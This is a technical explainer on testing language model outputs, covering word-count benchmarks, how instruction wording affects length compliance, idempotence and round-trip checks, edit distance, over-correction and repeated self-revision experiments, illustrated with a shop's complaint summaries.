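*LIFEBENCH* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) measured how well models kept to lengths from 16 to 8,192 words. Its 360 tasks, in English and Chinese, include answering questions, summarising long texts and writing stories. The benchmark combines each task with ten lengths and three kinds of limit ("equal to", "at most" and "at least"), which gives 10,800 test items. For Chinese, it counts characters instead of words.

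The basic measure is the relative deviation from the requested length:

LD = (actual length − requested length) / requested length

An average of this measure can be misleading, because a text that is half the requested length cancels out one that is half as long again. LIFEBench therefore converts each deviation into a score between 0 and 100. For an exact target, the score is

- 100 × e^(5 × LD) if the text is too short
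- 100 × e^(−2 × LD) if the text is too long or exactly right

For a target of 20 words, an 18-word text has a deviation of −0.1 and scores about 61. A 22-word text has a deviation of +0.1 and scores about 82. Zhang and colleagues penalise short texts more heavily because a reader can delete surplus words. That makes sense for an essay, but the shop needs the opposite, because its limit allows 18 words and forbids 22.

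The scores depended heavily on the kind of limit. These are averages over all ten lengths:

| Model | Equal to | At most | At least |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 75.4 | 99.5 | 97.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning | 61.3 | 96.5 | 93.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.0 | 96.1 | 95.5 |
| GPT-4o | 49.1 | 97.0 | 72.6 |

The other 22 models all scored below 60 on exact targets. Upper limits were much easier, as one would expect, since a model can meet them by writing very little. A high score for "at most" is therefore weak evidence that a model can control the length of its output.

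Longer exact targets were also harder to hit. For targets of up to 128 words, o3-mini always scored above 80, and 18 of the 26 models scored at least 60. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell from 81 to 37 as the target rose from 256 to 2,048 words. At 4,096 words and above, no model consistently scored more than 40. Nearly all the models did worse in Chinese than in English, and most tended to write too much in Chinese.

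The models missed length targets partly because they couldn't tell how much they had written. When Zhang and colleagues asked them to add a word count to their texts, GLM-4-9B-Chat gave the number from the instruction even when its text had a different length. A developer therefore can't replace the length check by asking the model to count. Reasoning helped with short targets. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, wrote a draft in its reasoning, counted the words and revised the draft, but this didn't work at 8,192 words.

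All these models date from early 2025 or before, so the scores are out of date. The findings more likely to still hold are that models meet upper limits more easily than exact ones and that a model's own word count is unreliable. The experiments by Zhan and colleagues, which cover short answers, are much more recent.

### The same limit in different words

Benchmarks usually state each limit in one fixed sentence. Zhan and colleagues built a test suite called WISE to test whether the wording matters. They wrote 100 short factual tasks, each with a target of exactly 5, 8, 10 or 12 words, and gave them to thirteen models from seven companies in June 2026. Each model answered every version of every task three times. The checker split the whole visible reply at spaces and accepted only the exact count.

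The main results cover eleven models. In the table, N stands for the target.

| Instruction | Replies with the exact count |
|---|---|
| Do not fail to answer using exactly N words. | 50.1% |
| Answer using exactly N words. | 49.5% |
| Avoid giving an answer that is not exactly N words. | 46.9% |
| Never use more or fewer than N words. | 40.8% |
| Do not use more or fewer than N words. | 39.0% |
| Avoid using any number of words other than N. | 28.9% |

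The tasks, targets and checker were the same in every row. The plain wording scored 49.5 percent and the worst scored 28.9, so changing the wording alone lowered the score by more than 20 points. Negative phrasing can't be the whole explanation, because the double negative in the first row scored as well as the plain instruction.

Zhan and colleagues then tested two other possible causes on nine models, the length of the instruction and the position of the number. With the plain wording, 54.9 percent of replies had the right count. This fell to 48.2 percent with a longer positive sentence ("Your answer should consist of a total of exactly N words"). It fell to 36.7 percent with a positive sentence that put the number at the end ("The total number of words in your answer should be exactly N"), close to the 33.8 percent for the same models with the worst wording in the table.

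The number's position doesn't fully explain the results either, since "Avoid giving an answer that is not exactly N words" also has its number late and did well. Across all the wordings in these experiments, including four more that Zhan and colleagues tried later, every one containing the phrase "exactly N words" scored within 7 points of the plain instruction, and every other wording scored more than 8 points below it. The experiments weren't designed to test whether the phrase makes the difference, so this is only a hypothesis, but a developer loses nothing by using it.

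Models also differ widely in ways the averages don't show. In the test of length and position, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.7 percent with the plain wording and 83.0 percent with the wording that was worst on average. Its score fell to 35.7 percent when a positive sentence ended with the number. No single wording is hardest for every model, so the shop would have to test its own prompt on its own model.

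Wording can change which model looks best, and so might change which one a team chooses. One of the four later wordings, "Use no word count except N," lowered the average to 18.7 percent. Of the 54 model pairs without a tie, 13 (24.1 percent) changed order compared with the plain wording. Claude Opus 4.8 dropped from first place to fifth, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 took the lead.

An instruction can be clear to people and still lower a model's score. Five people judged whether each of these wordings required exactly N words, for all four targets. Two of the 20 judgements on "Use no word count except N", which is arguably a strange instruction, were "no". All 20 were "yes" for "Your answer should have no length other than N words", yet that wording still scored 12.2 points below the plain one.

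The effect was smaller for looser limits. For the range of 8 to 12 words, the worst of three wordings lowered the average from 89.4 to 80.6 percent. Claude Sonnet 4.6 barely changed, while Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 73.7 to 49.3 percent. An upper limit such as the shop's is even looser, so wording probably matters less there, although WISE didn't include an upper limit.

The direction reversed in a small test with JSON, where the "avoid" wording gave the highest share of valid replies, 20.6 percent against 13.1 percent for the plain request. The checker rejected any reply with text outside the record, which may explain why both figures are low.

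### Rewording and small changes

Dong and colleagues studied a wider range of changes with a benchmark called IFEval++. They expanded each of IFEval's 541 prompts into a group of ten: the original, three rewordings, three versions with an extra harmless instruction, and three with a slightly different limit or task. A model gets credit for a group only if it passes all ten.

GPT-5 passed 95.9 percent of the original prompts but passed all ten versions in only 78.4 percent of the groups. For the original and its three rewordings alone, it passed every version in 90.4 percent of the groups. Some of this decline is due to arithmetic rather than sensitivity to small changes, because a single failure fails the whole group. If a model passed each version with a probability of 0.959, and the ten results were independent, it would pass all ten only about 66 percent of the time (0.959¹⁰ ≈ 0.66). GPT-5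 did better than that, presumably because its failures were concentrated in certain groups. The lower score is still useful to a business that needs every customer's request to work, but it doesn't prove that the new versions were harder than the originals.

In a smaller experiment, the same team gave Qwen3-8B 48 prompts with word limits and varied the limit from 50 to 800 in steps of 10. Changing "at most 600" to "at most 610" could turn many passes into failures. The texts that passed at 600 words would also have passed at 610, so these failures can't mean that the model was unable to write a short enough text.

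### Why else a count might fail

When replies miss a word target, the fault may lie in the code that runs the model and saves its replies, and the scores alone won't show this. WISE's main results leave out two Gemini models because their saved replies averaged about three words whatever the target. Gemini 2.5 Flash hit the 5-word target 30.4 percent of the time and never hit 8, 10 or 12. Zhan and colleagues found no sign that the output cap had cut the replies off. But they hadn't kept the raw responses, so they couldn't rule out that their own code had saved only part of each reply.

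A model may also refuse the task or end its reply early. In LIFEBench, both became much more common above 4,096 words, and at 8,192 words such replies made up more than 10 percent of the total on average. They fail the length check, but we can't infer from that how long a text the model could have written.

Some prompts are themselves flawed or ambiguous. Dong and colleagues corrected a number of these in IFEval before running their tests. IFEval already excluded combinations of instructions that made no sense, such as five paragraphs in fewer than 20 words.

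WISE ran GPT-5.5 with reasoning switched off, so the model could not draft an answer and count the words before replying. It scored 62.7 percent with the plain wording and would probably do better with reasoning on.

The shop can separate some of these causes with little effort. If it saves every raw reply, an employee can check whether the model wrote too much or the code counted wrong. Rerunning a failed complaint with a plainer instruction shows whether the wording caused the failure. Plotting reply length against requested length would reveal a fault like the one with Gemini, because the replies would stay the same length when the target changed.

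### What length reveals about content

Some content errors do change the length, most obviously truncation. If a faulty setting cuts the kettle summary off after "Kettle arrived with a cracked lid; customer received no" but the software still closes the field properly, the record parses and its nine words are well within the limit. A minimum of ten words would catch this error but would also reject the complete six-word summary "Toaster broke; customer wants a refund".

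A very short summary of a long complaint may leave out something important. Its length alone can't show whether it does, because a 300-word complaint may report only that a toaster is broken. A change across many summaries is stronger evidence. If the typical length drops from 17 words to 4 overnight, the cause is more likely to be a new setting or model than a sudden change in the customers.

Padding is easier to detect when the complaint is short. The toaster customer wrote only seven words: "my toaster broke, I want a refund". A 20-word summary of that message must repeat itself, add empty phrases or make something up. The shop could flag any summary longer than its complaint without having to understand what the complaint means. This check wouldn't find padding in the kettle summary, because that complaint has 43 words.

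Most false statements leave no trace in the length. Here are two summaries of the kettle complaint:

> Brightwell kettle arrived with a cracked lid; customer wrote the next day, received no reply, and now wants a refund.

> Brightwell kettle arrived with a cracked lid; customer wrote the next day, received no reply, and now wants a replacement.

Both summaries have exactly 20 words under every counting rule discussed here except the publishers' convention, since neither contains a hyphen or an apostrophe. A length check therefore has to give them the same result, even though the one that ends in "refund" is true and the one that ends in "replacement" is false. The customer explicitly asked for money, not a replacement.

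A pass also doesn't make a summary much more likely to be true. GPT-4.1 mini kept 97.0 percent of its answers within the range of 8 to 12 words. If the shop's model did as well, a pass would raise the chance that a summary is correct by a factor of only 1/0.97, or about 1.03, according to the formula used for the format check.

The shop could catch this particular error with another countable instruction, requiring the word "refund" in the summary whenever the refund flag is true. IFEval uses the same kind of keyword check. The check would reject the summary ending in "replacement". It would also reject a correct summary with the words "wants the money back" in place of "refund", and it would accept a false one in which the shop had already paid the refund.

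## How to test whether a second application changes the output

An idempotence check can sometimes find errors that a schema and a word counter can't, such as a grammatical error in a summary. The developer runs the same model on its output, with the same instruction, and looks for changes. If the model corrects something, the first output may have contained a mistake.

### Idempotence in ordinary software

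Sorting is the textbook example. Sorting the list 3, 1, 2 gives 1, 2, 3, and sorting that result changes nothing. Hypothesis, a Python library that tests functions on random inputs, has a template for this property, and Hypothesis' *Integrations Reference* illustrates it with a sorting function. The core of such a test takes three lines:

```python
once = sorted(numbers)
twice = sorted(once)
assert once == twice
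```

Running a sorting function again on its own output tests it without needing a correctly sorted list for comparison. This can catch a function that stops too early, such as one that goes through the list only once, swapping neighbours that are in the wrong order. It turns 3, 2, 1 into 2, 1, 3, and a second run turns that into 1, 2, 3, so the function fails the test. But the test misses a function that sorts correctly and drops duplicates, because it turns 3, 1, 3 into 1, 3, which further runs leave unchanged.

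Python developers rarely test for idempotence. *Property-based testing in Python* (de Oliveira, Corgozinho and colleagues, 2026) classifies a random sample of 367 Hypothesis tests from open-source projects. None checked idempotence, while 51 checked whether a second function undoes the first. With a sample this size, the true share of idempotence tests could still be up to about 0.8 percent. The two raters agreed only moderately before discussing their differences, so the categories are also somewhat uncertain.

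Code formatters are a closer parallel to language models because they rewrite text. Black, a Python formatter, changes a program's layout but not its behavior. After reformatting a file, Black formats the result again and reports an error if anything changes. This check finds bugs in Black. One user reported the error "Black produced different code on the second pass of the formatter", and the project labels such bugs "unstable formatting". In 2026, version 26.5.1 fixed another case.

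*Run second pass of formatter*, a proposed change to Black's code, deals with commas that are optional on the first pass but forced on the second, which can alter the layout. It would work around the problem by running the formatter twice before returning the result. This helps if the text stops changing after two passes, but it doesn't fix the cause.

Black also checks that the new file has effectively the same syntax tree as the original, according to its documentation, *The uncompromising code formatter*. A syntax tree represents the code's structure without its layout. A formatter that replaced every file with the same one-line program would pass the second-pass check but fail this comparison. The shop has no equivalent of the syntax tree for complaints, so it can copy only the second-pass check.

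### What a change on the second pass proves

Let f be the whole operation, including the model, its prompt, its settings and any code that cleans up the reply. Let T be the set of acceptable outputs. For proofreading, T contains every text without language errors. Suppose that

- (a) f(x) is in T, and
- (b) f(t) = t for every text t in T.

Let y = f(x) be the first output. Then y is in T by (a), so f(y) = y by (b). Substituting f(x) for y gives f(f(x)) = f(x).

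If the second pass changes the text, either the first output wasn't acceptable or the operation alters texts that were already acceptable. The change alone doesn't show which, or whether the second version is better. *RIVET* (Alharthi, Koduru and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to software that edits voice recordings. Once an output has reached the target set, further applications should leave it unchanged.

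Passing this test does not prove that the output is free of errors or that the function leaves grammatical input unchanged. A function that returns its input always passes, even if the input is full of spelling mistakes. A function that answers every complaint with "Customer wants a refund." also passes, because it gives the same answer to its own output, but it replaces every other grammatical sentence with that one.

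Even when both conditions hold, an output free of language errors may misreport what the customer wrote. The developer could define T more strictly, as the set of accurate summaries of one complaint, and the derivation would still work. But a second run can't test accuracy if its only input is the summary.

The derivation also assumes that f is a fixed function, but a language model may return a text unchanged on one run and edit it on the next. So (b) holds with some probability, which the developer has to measure.

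### Which tasks should be idempotent

The check makes sense only if the instruction implies that a finished text should stay the same.

| Instruction | Should f(f(x)) = f(x) hold? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Correct the spelling and grammar | Yes | A correct text needs no corrections |
| Write all dates as year-month-day | Yes | The dates already have that form |
| Shorten to at most 20 words | Yes | The text is already short enough |
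| Shorten by half | No | 40 words become 20, then 10 |
| Paraphrase this text | No | The task is to change the wording |
| Improve this text | No | The instruction doesn't define a finished text |

Chen and colleagues require that a tester can logically deduce a metamorphic relation from the intended algorithm. Idempotence meets this standard for "Correct the spelling" but not for "Improve this text", which suggests that any text could be better. A model told to improve a text may stop making improvements after a few passes, but it hasn't broken the instruction if it continues.

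It is unclear whether "Summarise in at most 20 words" should be idempotent. If the first run returns an 18-word summary, the second could return it unchanged or shorten it to 12 words, and both outputs would be within the limit. The developer can settle this by adding "If the text already has at most 20 words, return it unchanged." This sentence has to be in the prompt on both runs, because otherwise the second run is a different operation.

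A wrong output can pass this test even when the task should be idempotent, as with normalising dates. A customer who writes "3/2/2026" means 3 February in Britain and 2 March in the United States. If the model writes 2026-03-02 for a British customer, the date is wrong, but a second application leaves it unchanged because it is already in the required form.

### Round trips and repeated questions

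In a round trip, one operation must undo another, so that g(f(x)) = x. Hypothesis has a separate template for round trips and gives converting data to JSON and back as an example. An operation can be idempotent or reversible without being both. Sorting is idempotent, but no function can recover the original order from a sorted list. Reversing the letters of "kettle" gives "elttek", and reversing them again restores the word, so the round trip succeeds but the second application changes the output.

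A developer can also run a round-trip test by translating a complaint into German and back into English. This can reveal lost information because the developer compares the final text with the original, which an idempotence check never does. But the wording may change even when both translations are good, and an error may come from either one.

*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026) tests document editing by asking models to make an edit and then reverse it. The team first tried all 2,125 edit tasks on two models, with five runs for each pair of edits. When every tested model scored below 80 percent on a task, a language model classified the cause as scoring code that failed to recognise a good result, prompts that made the round trip impossible even for a perfect model, or a failure by the tested models. Developers should sort failed idempotence checks the same way, because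 faults in the comparison code or the prompt can also cause them.

Idempotence is easy to confuse with round-trip consistency. Alharthi and colleagues introduce idempotence with the idea that changing an attribute of a voice and then changing it back should restore the original recording, which is a round trip. Their training method is closer to true idempotence, since it penalises differences that appear when the system processes its own output.

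Asking the same question twice is a different test, which only measures how much the replies vary. A model that writes 9 February every time passes, while one that writes two different but equally good summaries fails. Hypothesis's template for functions that should return equal values covers this case.

### Running the check

A basic version has six steps:

1. State in the prompt what the model should do with a text that needs no change.
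2. Run the prompt on the original input and save the output without any added introduction. Goto, Sakai and Watanabe (2026), in *Edit-level Majority Voting Mitigates Over-Correction in LLM-based Grammatical Error Correction*, give the example "Okay, this is the corrected sentence:". If this line stayed in the text, the second run would have a good reason to remove it.
3. Start a new conversation with the same prompt and give the model only the saved output. In the old conversation, the model would still see the original input and its first answer, so it would be doing a different task.
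4. Keep the model version, the sampling settings, the output limit and any schema the same.
5. Compare the two outputs by a rule chosen in advance.
6. Run the same prompt on a set of texts that need no change, and count how many it alters.

Black's stability policy shows why the version matters in step 4. Under the policy, formatted code stays unchanged with the same options in any other release from the same calendar year, but the first release of a new year may format it differently. A change after such an upgrade isn't a sign of instability, because a different formatter made it. The same applies if a provider updates a model between the two runs, because the developer is then comparing f₂(f₁(x)) with f₁(x), which the derivation doesn't cover.

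The code formatter Black skips the second pass if the first changed nothing, because it would give the same result again. This shortcut is unsafe with a language model because, as Zheng and colleagues point out, its replies can vary even under fixed settings. It is better to repeat the second pass several times and record how often the text changes. A summary that the model edits in nine of ten runs deserves more attention than one it edits in a single run.

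### Comparing the two outputs

The simplest test is to compare the first and second outputs exactly, but this counts an extra space as a change. For JSON records, the code should parse both outputs and compare the fields, so that spacing and field order don't matter. It can then compare dates, product names and true-or-false flags exactly.

For free text, a developer may want to know how much has changed. The usual measure is edit distance, also known as Levenshtein distance. It is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one sequence into another. The units can be characters or words. Let D(i, j) be the distance between the first i units of text A and the first j units of text B. A program starts with D(i, 0) = i and D(0, j) = j, then fills in the remaining values by taking the smallest of

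- D(i − 1, j) + 1, which deletes a unit from A
- D(i, j − 1) + 1, which inserts a unit from B
- D(i − 1, j − 1) + s, where s is 0 if the two current units match and 1 if one has to replace the other

Dividing the final distance by the length of the longer text gives a normalised distance between 0 (identical) and 1. *When Models Edit Too Much* (Zhu, Lim and Kan, 2026) uses this measure for changes to program code. It measures distance in code tokens, such as names and operators, so that replacing a long variable name counts the same as replacing a short one.

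The kettle summary shows the weakness of the measure. It has 18 words and ends with "wants a refund". Here are two possible results of a second pass:

| Second version | Words edited | Normalised distance |
|---|---|---|
| Kettle arrived with cracked lid; customer got no reply to earlier message and wants a refund. | 3 | 0.17 |
| Kettle arrived with a cracked lid; customer received no reply to an earlier message and wants a replacement. | 1 | 0.06 |

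If the shop ignored distances below 0.1, it would flag the harmless rewording and miss the false statement. Comparing whole records by character would be worse. The kettle record has more than 200 characters, so changing the order date from the 9th to the 3rd gives a distance below 0.005. The shop should therefore compare the three factual fields exactly and use edit distance only for the summary.

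Edit distance is better at measuring unnecessary rewriting. Zhu and colleagues asked three experienced developers to compare 100 pairs of working repairs and choose the one more faithful to the original code. When the developers reached a decision, edit distance matched the majority's choice 96.9 percent of the time. But when the researchers examined 100 repairs with unusually large edits, about 18 percent of the clear cases were valid alternative fixes.

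### Over-correction and the clean-text control

Models often change text that is already correct. Goto and colleagues call this over-correction, and their main example is a model that rewrites grammatical text to make it more fluent. In an idempotence check, over-correction breaks condition (b) and causes false alarms.

A clean-text control measures how often a model edits text that has no errors. *CLFEC* (Kai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) included error-free paragraphs in a benchmark for proofreading Chinese professional writing. The instructions were to correct only clear errors and make as few changes as possible. With a plain prompt, GLM-4.7 and Kimi-K2.5 each made 0.33 edits per 100 characters of error-free text, Qwen3-235B made 0.34 and DeepSeek-V3.2 made 0.46. At these rates, a paragraph of the benchmark's average length, 466 characters, would receive about 1.5 to 2.1 needless edits.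 The models often gave vague reasons for their edits, such as "more formal" or "more standard".

An agent version, which had to list its planned corrections before making them, lowered the rate to 0.15 for GLM-4.7 and 0.39 for DeepSeek-V3.2 but raised it to 0.87 for Qwen3-235B. A control result therefore applies only to the combination of model and procedure that produced it.

Clean texts are hard to find. Kai and colleagues ran three commercial proofreading products on two million characters of professional writing, mostly from government websites, that editors had already reviewed. Human reviewers confirmed an average of about four errors per 10,000 characters for each product. To clean the benchmark's own texts, the team had models suggest corrections and people decide which ones to accept. If a developer instead counted a text as clean whenever the model left it unchanged, the measured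 rate of over-correction would be zero by definition.

The control texts should also resemble the outputs in length, subject and style. A model might edit an employee's prose more often than its own, so control texts written by employees could lead to an overestimate of how often the model alters good outputs. The best controls are probably outputs that a person has checked and found free of errors.

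Over-correction is also common in programming. Zhu and colleagues inserted small bugs into 400 working programs, so they knew the smallest repair for each. In one case, changing a single line was enough to pass all five tests. GPT-5.4's version also passed, but it deleted five lines and added 60. *How Do Developers Edit AI-Generated Code* (2026) reports that frontier models edited an average of 3.5 lines unnecessarily when they tried to continue a developer's changes, and that 71 percent of their errors came from undoing the developer's edits. The shop could check whether the model similarly undoes an employee's corrections when a record corrected by hand goes through it again.

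Zhu and colleagues found that models made fewer unnecessary edits when asked to keep as much of the original code as possible. The normalised edit distance beyond the smallest repair fell from 0.195 to 0.131 on average over 50 model settings, and from 0.299 to 0.159 for GPT-5.5 with high reasoning effort. The share of successful repairs also rose by 2.3 percentage points.

Other remedies make the model miss more real errors. Goto and colleagues generated eight corrections of each sentence and kept only the edits that appeared in a minimum number of them. On a set of English web texts with few errors, the method worked best when it kept only edits that appeared in all eight. With Llama-3.1-8B, the share of edits that were right rose from 19.8 to 37.9 percent, but the share of real errors that the model corrected fell from 61.5 to 33.1 percent. If the shop used this method for its second pass,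 it would get fewer false alarms but miss more errors.

### Estimating the share of faulty outputs

The control makes it possible to estimate how many first outputs were faulty, meaning outside T. Suppose the second pass changes 20 percent of clean texts and 25 percent of the model's outputs. Let q be the share of outputs that are faulty, and assume that the second pass changes every one of them. It also changes 20 percent of the correct outputs, so

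0.25 = q + 0.20 × (1 − q)

q = (0.25 − 0.20) / 0.80 = 0.0625

About 6 percent of the outputs were faulty. In a set of 1,600, for example, 100 would be faulty, and the second pass would change all of them and 300 of the 1,500 correct outputs. Three out of four of those 400 changes would be false alarms, so a developer who counted every change as a fault would overestimate the fault rate by a factor of four.

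The estimate depends on several assumptions. The most doubtful is that the second pass changes every faulty output, because a model that overlooked an error once may well overlook it again. If the second pass changes a share d of the faulty outputs and a share c of the correct ones, and r is the share of all outputs that change, the general formula is

q = (r − c) / (d − c)

With d = 0.60, the same results imply that 12.5 percent of outputs were faulty, so 6 percent is a minimum if the other assumptions hold. When d is close to c, the check barely distinguishes faulty outputs from correct ones, so the formula becomes useless.

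The estimate also assumes that the model changes clean control texts and its own correct outputs at the same rate. If it changes only 10 percent of its correct outputs, the estimate rises from 6 to about 17 percent (0.15 divided by 0.90). Errors in the supposedly clean texts also distort the estimate, usually by making c too high and q too low.

Small samples add uncertainty. With 200 clean texts and 200 outputs, a difference of 5 points could easily be due to chance, and a 95 percent interval for q runs from zero to about 16 percent. With 2,000 of each, the interval runs from about 3 to 9 percent.

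### The complaint summary

The shop's prompt has no instruction for inputs that are already records, so the shop would have to add one telling the model to return finished records unchanged. A model could then pass the check by copying every record it receives, including faulty ones. To find out whether the check can detect anything, the shop could give the model some records with planted faults, such as a misspelt word or a 25-word summary, and count how many it repairs, which gives a rough value for d.

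It is simpler to check the summary field by itself. Suppose a separate prompt asks the model to correct the language, shorten the text to at most 20 words if necessary, and otherwise return it unchanged. The shop runs this prompt on each new summary and then again on the result. Here are three possible outcomes:

| Summary after the first run | Second run | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Kettle arrived with a cracked lid; customer recieved no reply and wants a refund. | Corrects "recieved" | The first run left an error, so (a) failed |
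| Kettle arrived with a cracked lid; customer received no reply and wants a refund. | Changes "received" to "got" | The summary was already fine, so (b) failed |
| Kettle arrived with a cracked lid; customer received no reply and wants a replacement. | Changes nothing | The summary is false, and the check misses it |

The check is worth running for faults like the spelling mistake, because the first summary would pass both the schema and the word limit. If the summary's only fault were being longer than 20 words, a word counter would find it faster and more reliably.

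If the second run changes a record, an employee should look at both versions, and the shop shouldn't automatically replace the first with the second. The second run could make a correct record wrong, for example by filling the empty date field in the toaster record with today's date.

The shop could catch the wrong date in the kettle record by giving the model both the complaint and the record and asking it to correct any mistakes. That would be a review against the source, not a second application of the same operation. The model could find the error because the complaint gives both dates, though it might confuse them again.

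## What repeated application has shown in practice

An idempotence check applies an operation twice. Researchers have also fed models their own output for 5, 10, 15 and 300 rounds, and the results help explain what a change on the second pass means. Sometimes the text is still moving toward a version that further passes won't change. In other cases the model alternates between two wordings, neither better than the other.

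### Fifteen rounds of paraphrasing

In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) had eight models paraphrase 1,000 English sentences and then paraphrase the results, for 15 rounds. The texts tended to alternate between two forms rather than drifting further from the original. In one example, GPT-4o-mini wrote in round 7 that a Senate rule "serves as a safeguard", in round 8 that it "acts as a protection", and in round 9 that it "serves as a safeguard" again.

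To measure this, the team compared each version with the one two rounds earlier:

τ = 1 − (1 / (M − 2)) × Σ d(Tᵢ, Tᵢ₋₂), with the sum running from i = 3 to M

Here M is the number of rounds, Tᵢ is the text after round i, and d is the normalised edit distance. τ is 1 if every version is identical to the one two rounds before. On the sentences, τ was 0.60 for Llama-3-70B and 0.86 for Qwen2.5-7B. In a separate test on paragraphs, τ was 0.80 for paraphrasing and 0.86 for polishing.

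A high score doesn't prove that a text alternates, because a text that never changes also scores 1. Three invented sequences show the problem:

| Sequence | Distance from the previous version | Distance from the version before that | τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternates between two wordings | 0.40 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Stays the same | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Drifts slowly and never returns | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.90 |

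A developer therefore also needs to measure the distance between consecutive versions. For paraphrasing, Wang and colleagues compared every pair of versions and found that those from odd rounds resembled each other, as did those from even rounds. They report the same pattern for polishing, but a text that had almost stopped changing could also score 0.86.

The proposed explanation for the two-form cycle is that each form is a good paraphrase of the other. The model has to change the wording, and returning to the previous form is an easy way to do that. When the prompt also included the previous version and required something different from both it and the current one, the model cycled through three forms. The two-form cycle persisted under higher randomness, random switching among four prompts, and alternation among four models. A prompt that demanded more varied grammar weakened it from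 0.80 to 0.67.

The method probably made the cycles stronger than they would be in ordinary use, because the team generated ten candidates in each round and kept the most probable one. Picking a candidate at random made the cycles weaker. The models also date from 2024.

Paraphrasing isn't supposed to be idempotent, so none of this counts as a failure. But a proofreading model could do the same thing, for example by changing "received" to "got" in the kettle summary and then changing it back. If the output of a third pass matches the first but not the second, the model has undone its own edit, so at least one of the two edits was unnecessary or wrong.

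### Ten revisions of an abstract

Texts settle more readily when the instruction allows the model to leave them unchanged. Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?*, had GPT-5.5 revise the abstracts of 50 machine learning papers ten times each. They told the model to make the writing clearer and more concise, preserve all claims and numbers, and keep any sentence that was already optimal. They ran the experiment once at the default temperature, a setting that controls randomness, and once at temperature 0, which is meant to remove randomness.

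An abstract reached an exact fixed point when a revision returned it unchanged. It met a looser standard when two revisions in a row each had a normalised edit distance below 0.02 and changed the word count by less than 3 percent.

| | Temperature 0 | Default temperature |
|---|---|---|
| Reached an exact fixed point | 100% | 94% |
| Mean revisions to an exact fixed point | 2.60 | 4.66 |
| Met the looser standard | 100% | 100% |
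| Mean revisions to the looser standard | 1.38 | 2.42 |
| Unchanged by the tenth revision | 92% | 56% |

A strict two-pass check would probably reject many of these abstracts, because it compares only the first revision with the second and counts any difference as a failure. Wu and colleagues fitted a curve to the average change per revision at the default temperature:

Δₜ ≈ 0.0585 × e^(−0.923t) + 0.0070

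The first revision is t = 0, so the curve gives a distance of about 0.03 for the second, at t = 1. With each revision, the part of the distance above a small floor of 0.007 falls to about 40 percent of its previous value. The text soon settles, but usually not after a single pass. One application often isn't enough to reach the set of finished texts, so condition (a) of the earlier derivation fails.

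The last row of the table shows that the model wasn't deterministic even at temperature 0. All 50 abstracts had come back unchanged at least once, and a deterministic model would have kept returning them unchanged, but four changed in the tenth revision. At the default temperature, 47 abstracts reached an exact fixed point, but the last revision left only 28 unchanged, so 19 had started to change again.

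An "exact fixed point" in this experiment means only that the model returned the text unchanged once. A model with a 0.9 probability of leaving a text unchanged on each pass has about a 65 percent chance of changing it at least once in ten passes. Requiring several unchanged passes in a row is safer.

The looser standard avoids many false alarms but, like any limit on edit distance, can miss a small change that matters. Its thresholds suit texts the length of an abstract. A limit of 0.02 allows up to 29 single-character edits in a 1,500-character text, but only two in the 103-character kettle summary.

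The experiment covers one model and one kind of text, which the papers' authors had presumably already polished. A smaller run on 15 abstracts from 2020 gave similar results at temperature 0. The team didn't try the prompt without the instruction to keep optimal sentences, so we can't tell how much that instruction helped.

### The quality of the settled abstracts

Repeated revision could settle on a worse version, so the team also had another model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, judge ten of the temperature 0 sequences. It compared the original, the first revision and the tenth, and rated each from 1 to 5. The tenth revision won all ten comparisons. Average clarity rose from 4.0 to 5.0 and scientific style from 3.5 to 5.0, while all three versions got 5.0 for technical fidelity.

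This is some evidence that GPT-5.5 improved the writing, though it could also mean that the two models prefer similar styles. The evidence that the meaning was preserved is weaker, because the judge gave every text full marks for fidelity, which may be correct or may mean that it misses changes. The team could have tested this by inserting a few altered claims. Even if all ten verdicts were right, ten successes are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 26 percent.

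The experiment hardly measured whether the abstracts were accurate, because the judge compared them with each other and not with the papers. If an original abstract overstated the paper's results, a perfect editor following this prompt would have preserved the overstatement through all ten revisions.

### Five rounds of refactoring

Damage from repeated editing is easier to test for in programs, because they can be run. In *From Restructuring to Stabilization*, Peitek, Hess and Apel (2026) had GPT-5.1 refactor code (rewrite it without changing what it does), using 230 Java files from a public collection of textbook algorithms. Each file had three starting versions: the original, one with meaningless names and comments, and one without comments. The model refactored every version five times with each of three prompts, producing 10,350 outputs.

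The basic prompt was "Refactor this code for improved readability." With this prompt, the share of lines left unchanged rose in every round:

| Starting version | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 45% | 76% | 86% | 89% | 92% |
| Meaningless names and comments | 31% | 65% | 80% | 87% | 90% |
| No comments | 44% | 71% | 82% | 87% | 89% |

The original files already followed good practice, but the model still altered more than half of their lines in the first round. It split the code into more functions, from about three per file to about six over the five rounds, and removed nearly all the comments within functions. Peitek and colleagues didn't ask programmers whether the resulting code was easier to read. A developer who checked only rounds 4 and 5 would see a fairly stable operation and miss the large changes at the start.

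The paper also concludes that the three starting versions converged on similar code. They did converge on features such as the number of functions, but it is less clear that the code itself converged. Refactoring made the originals and the versions without comments less alike, lowering their similarity from 0.98 to about 0.87 on the paper's measure.

Another prompt asked for better readability, "especially with respect to identifier naming". With this prompt, the model kept renaming things, often switching between similar names. On average, it renamed something in 20.5 percent of the original files' lines per round, compared with 4.9 percent under the basic prompt. Each request was independent, so the model had no record of the names it had already tried and replaced. To find such reversals, the team compared each version with all the earlier ones. If a name changes from "total" to "sum"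 and back, comparing only neighbouring versions shows two edits but not that the original name has returned.

The collection had usable unit tests for 154 of the files. Of 59,489 test runs, 1,070 failed. Refactoring did not cause all of these failures, because the original files also failed some tests in the team's setup. The pass rate fell by less than one percentage point per round. After reading the failed cases, the team accepted superficial changes, such as a reworded error message.

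Most of the remaining faults affected unusual inputs, such as an empty list. Later rounds sometimes repaired these faults, but not reliably. If the first round removes the code that handles an empty list, the model gets only the new version in the second round, and that version may contain no sign that the old one worked. Further rounds can then leave the program unchanged but still wrong. The low failure rate also counts failed test runs rather than faulty programs, so a program with one broken edge case may still pass nearly all its tests.

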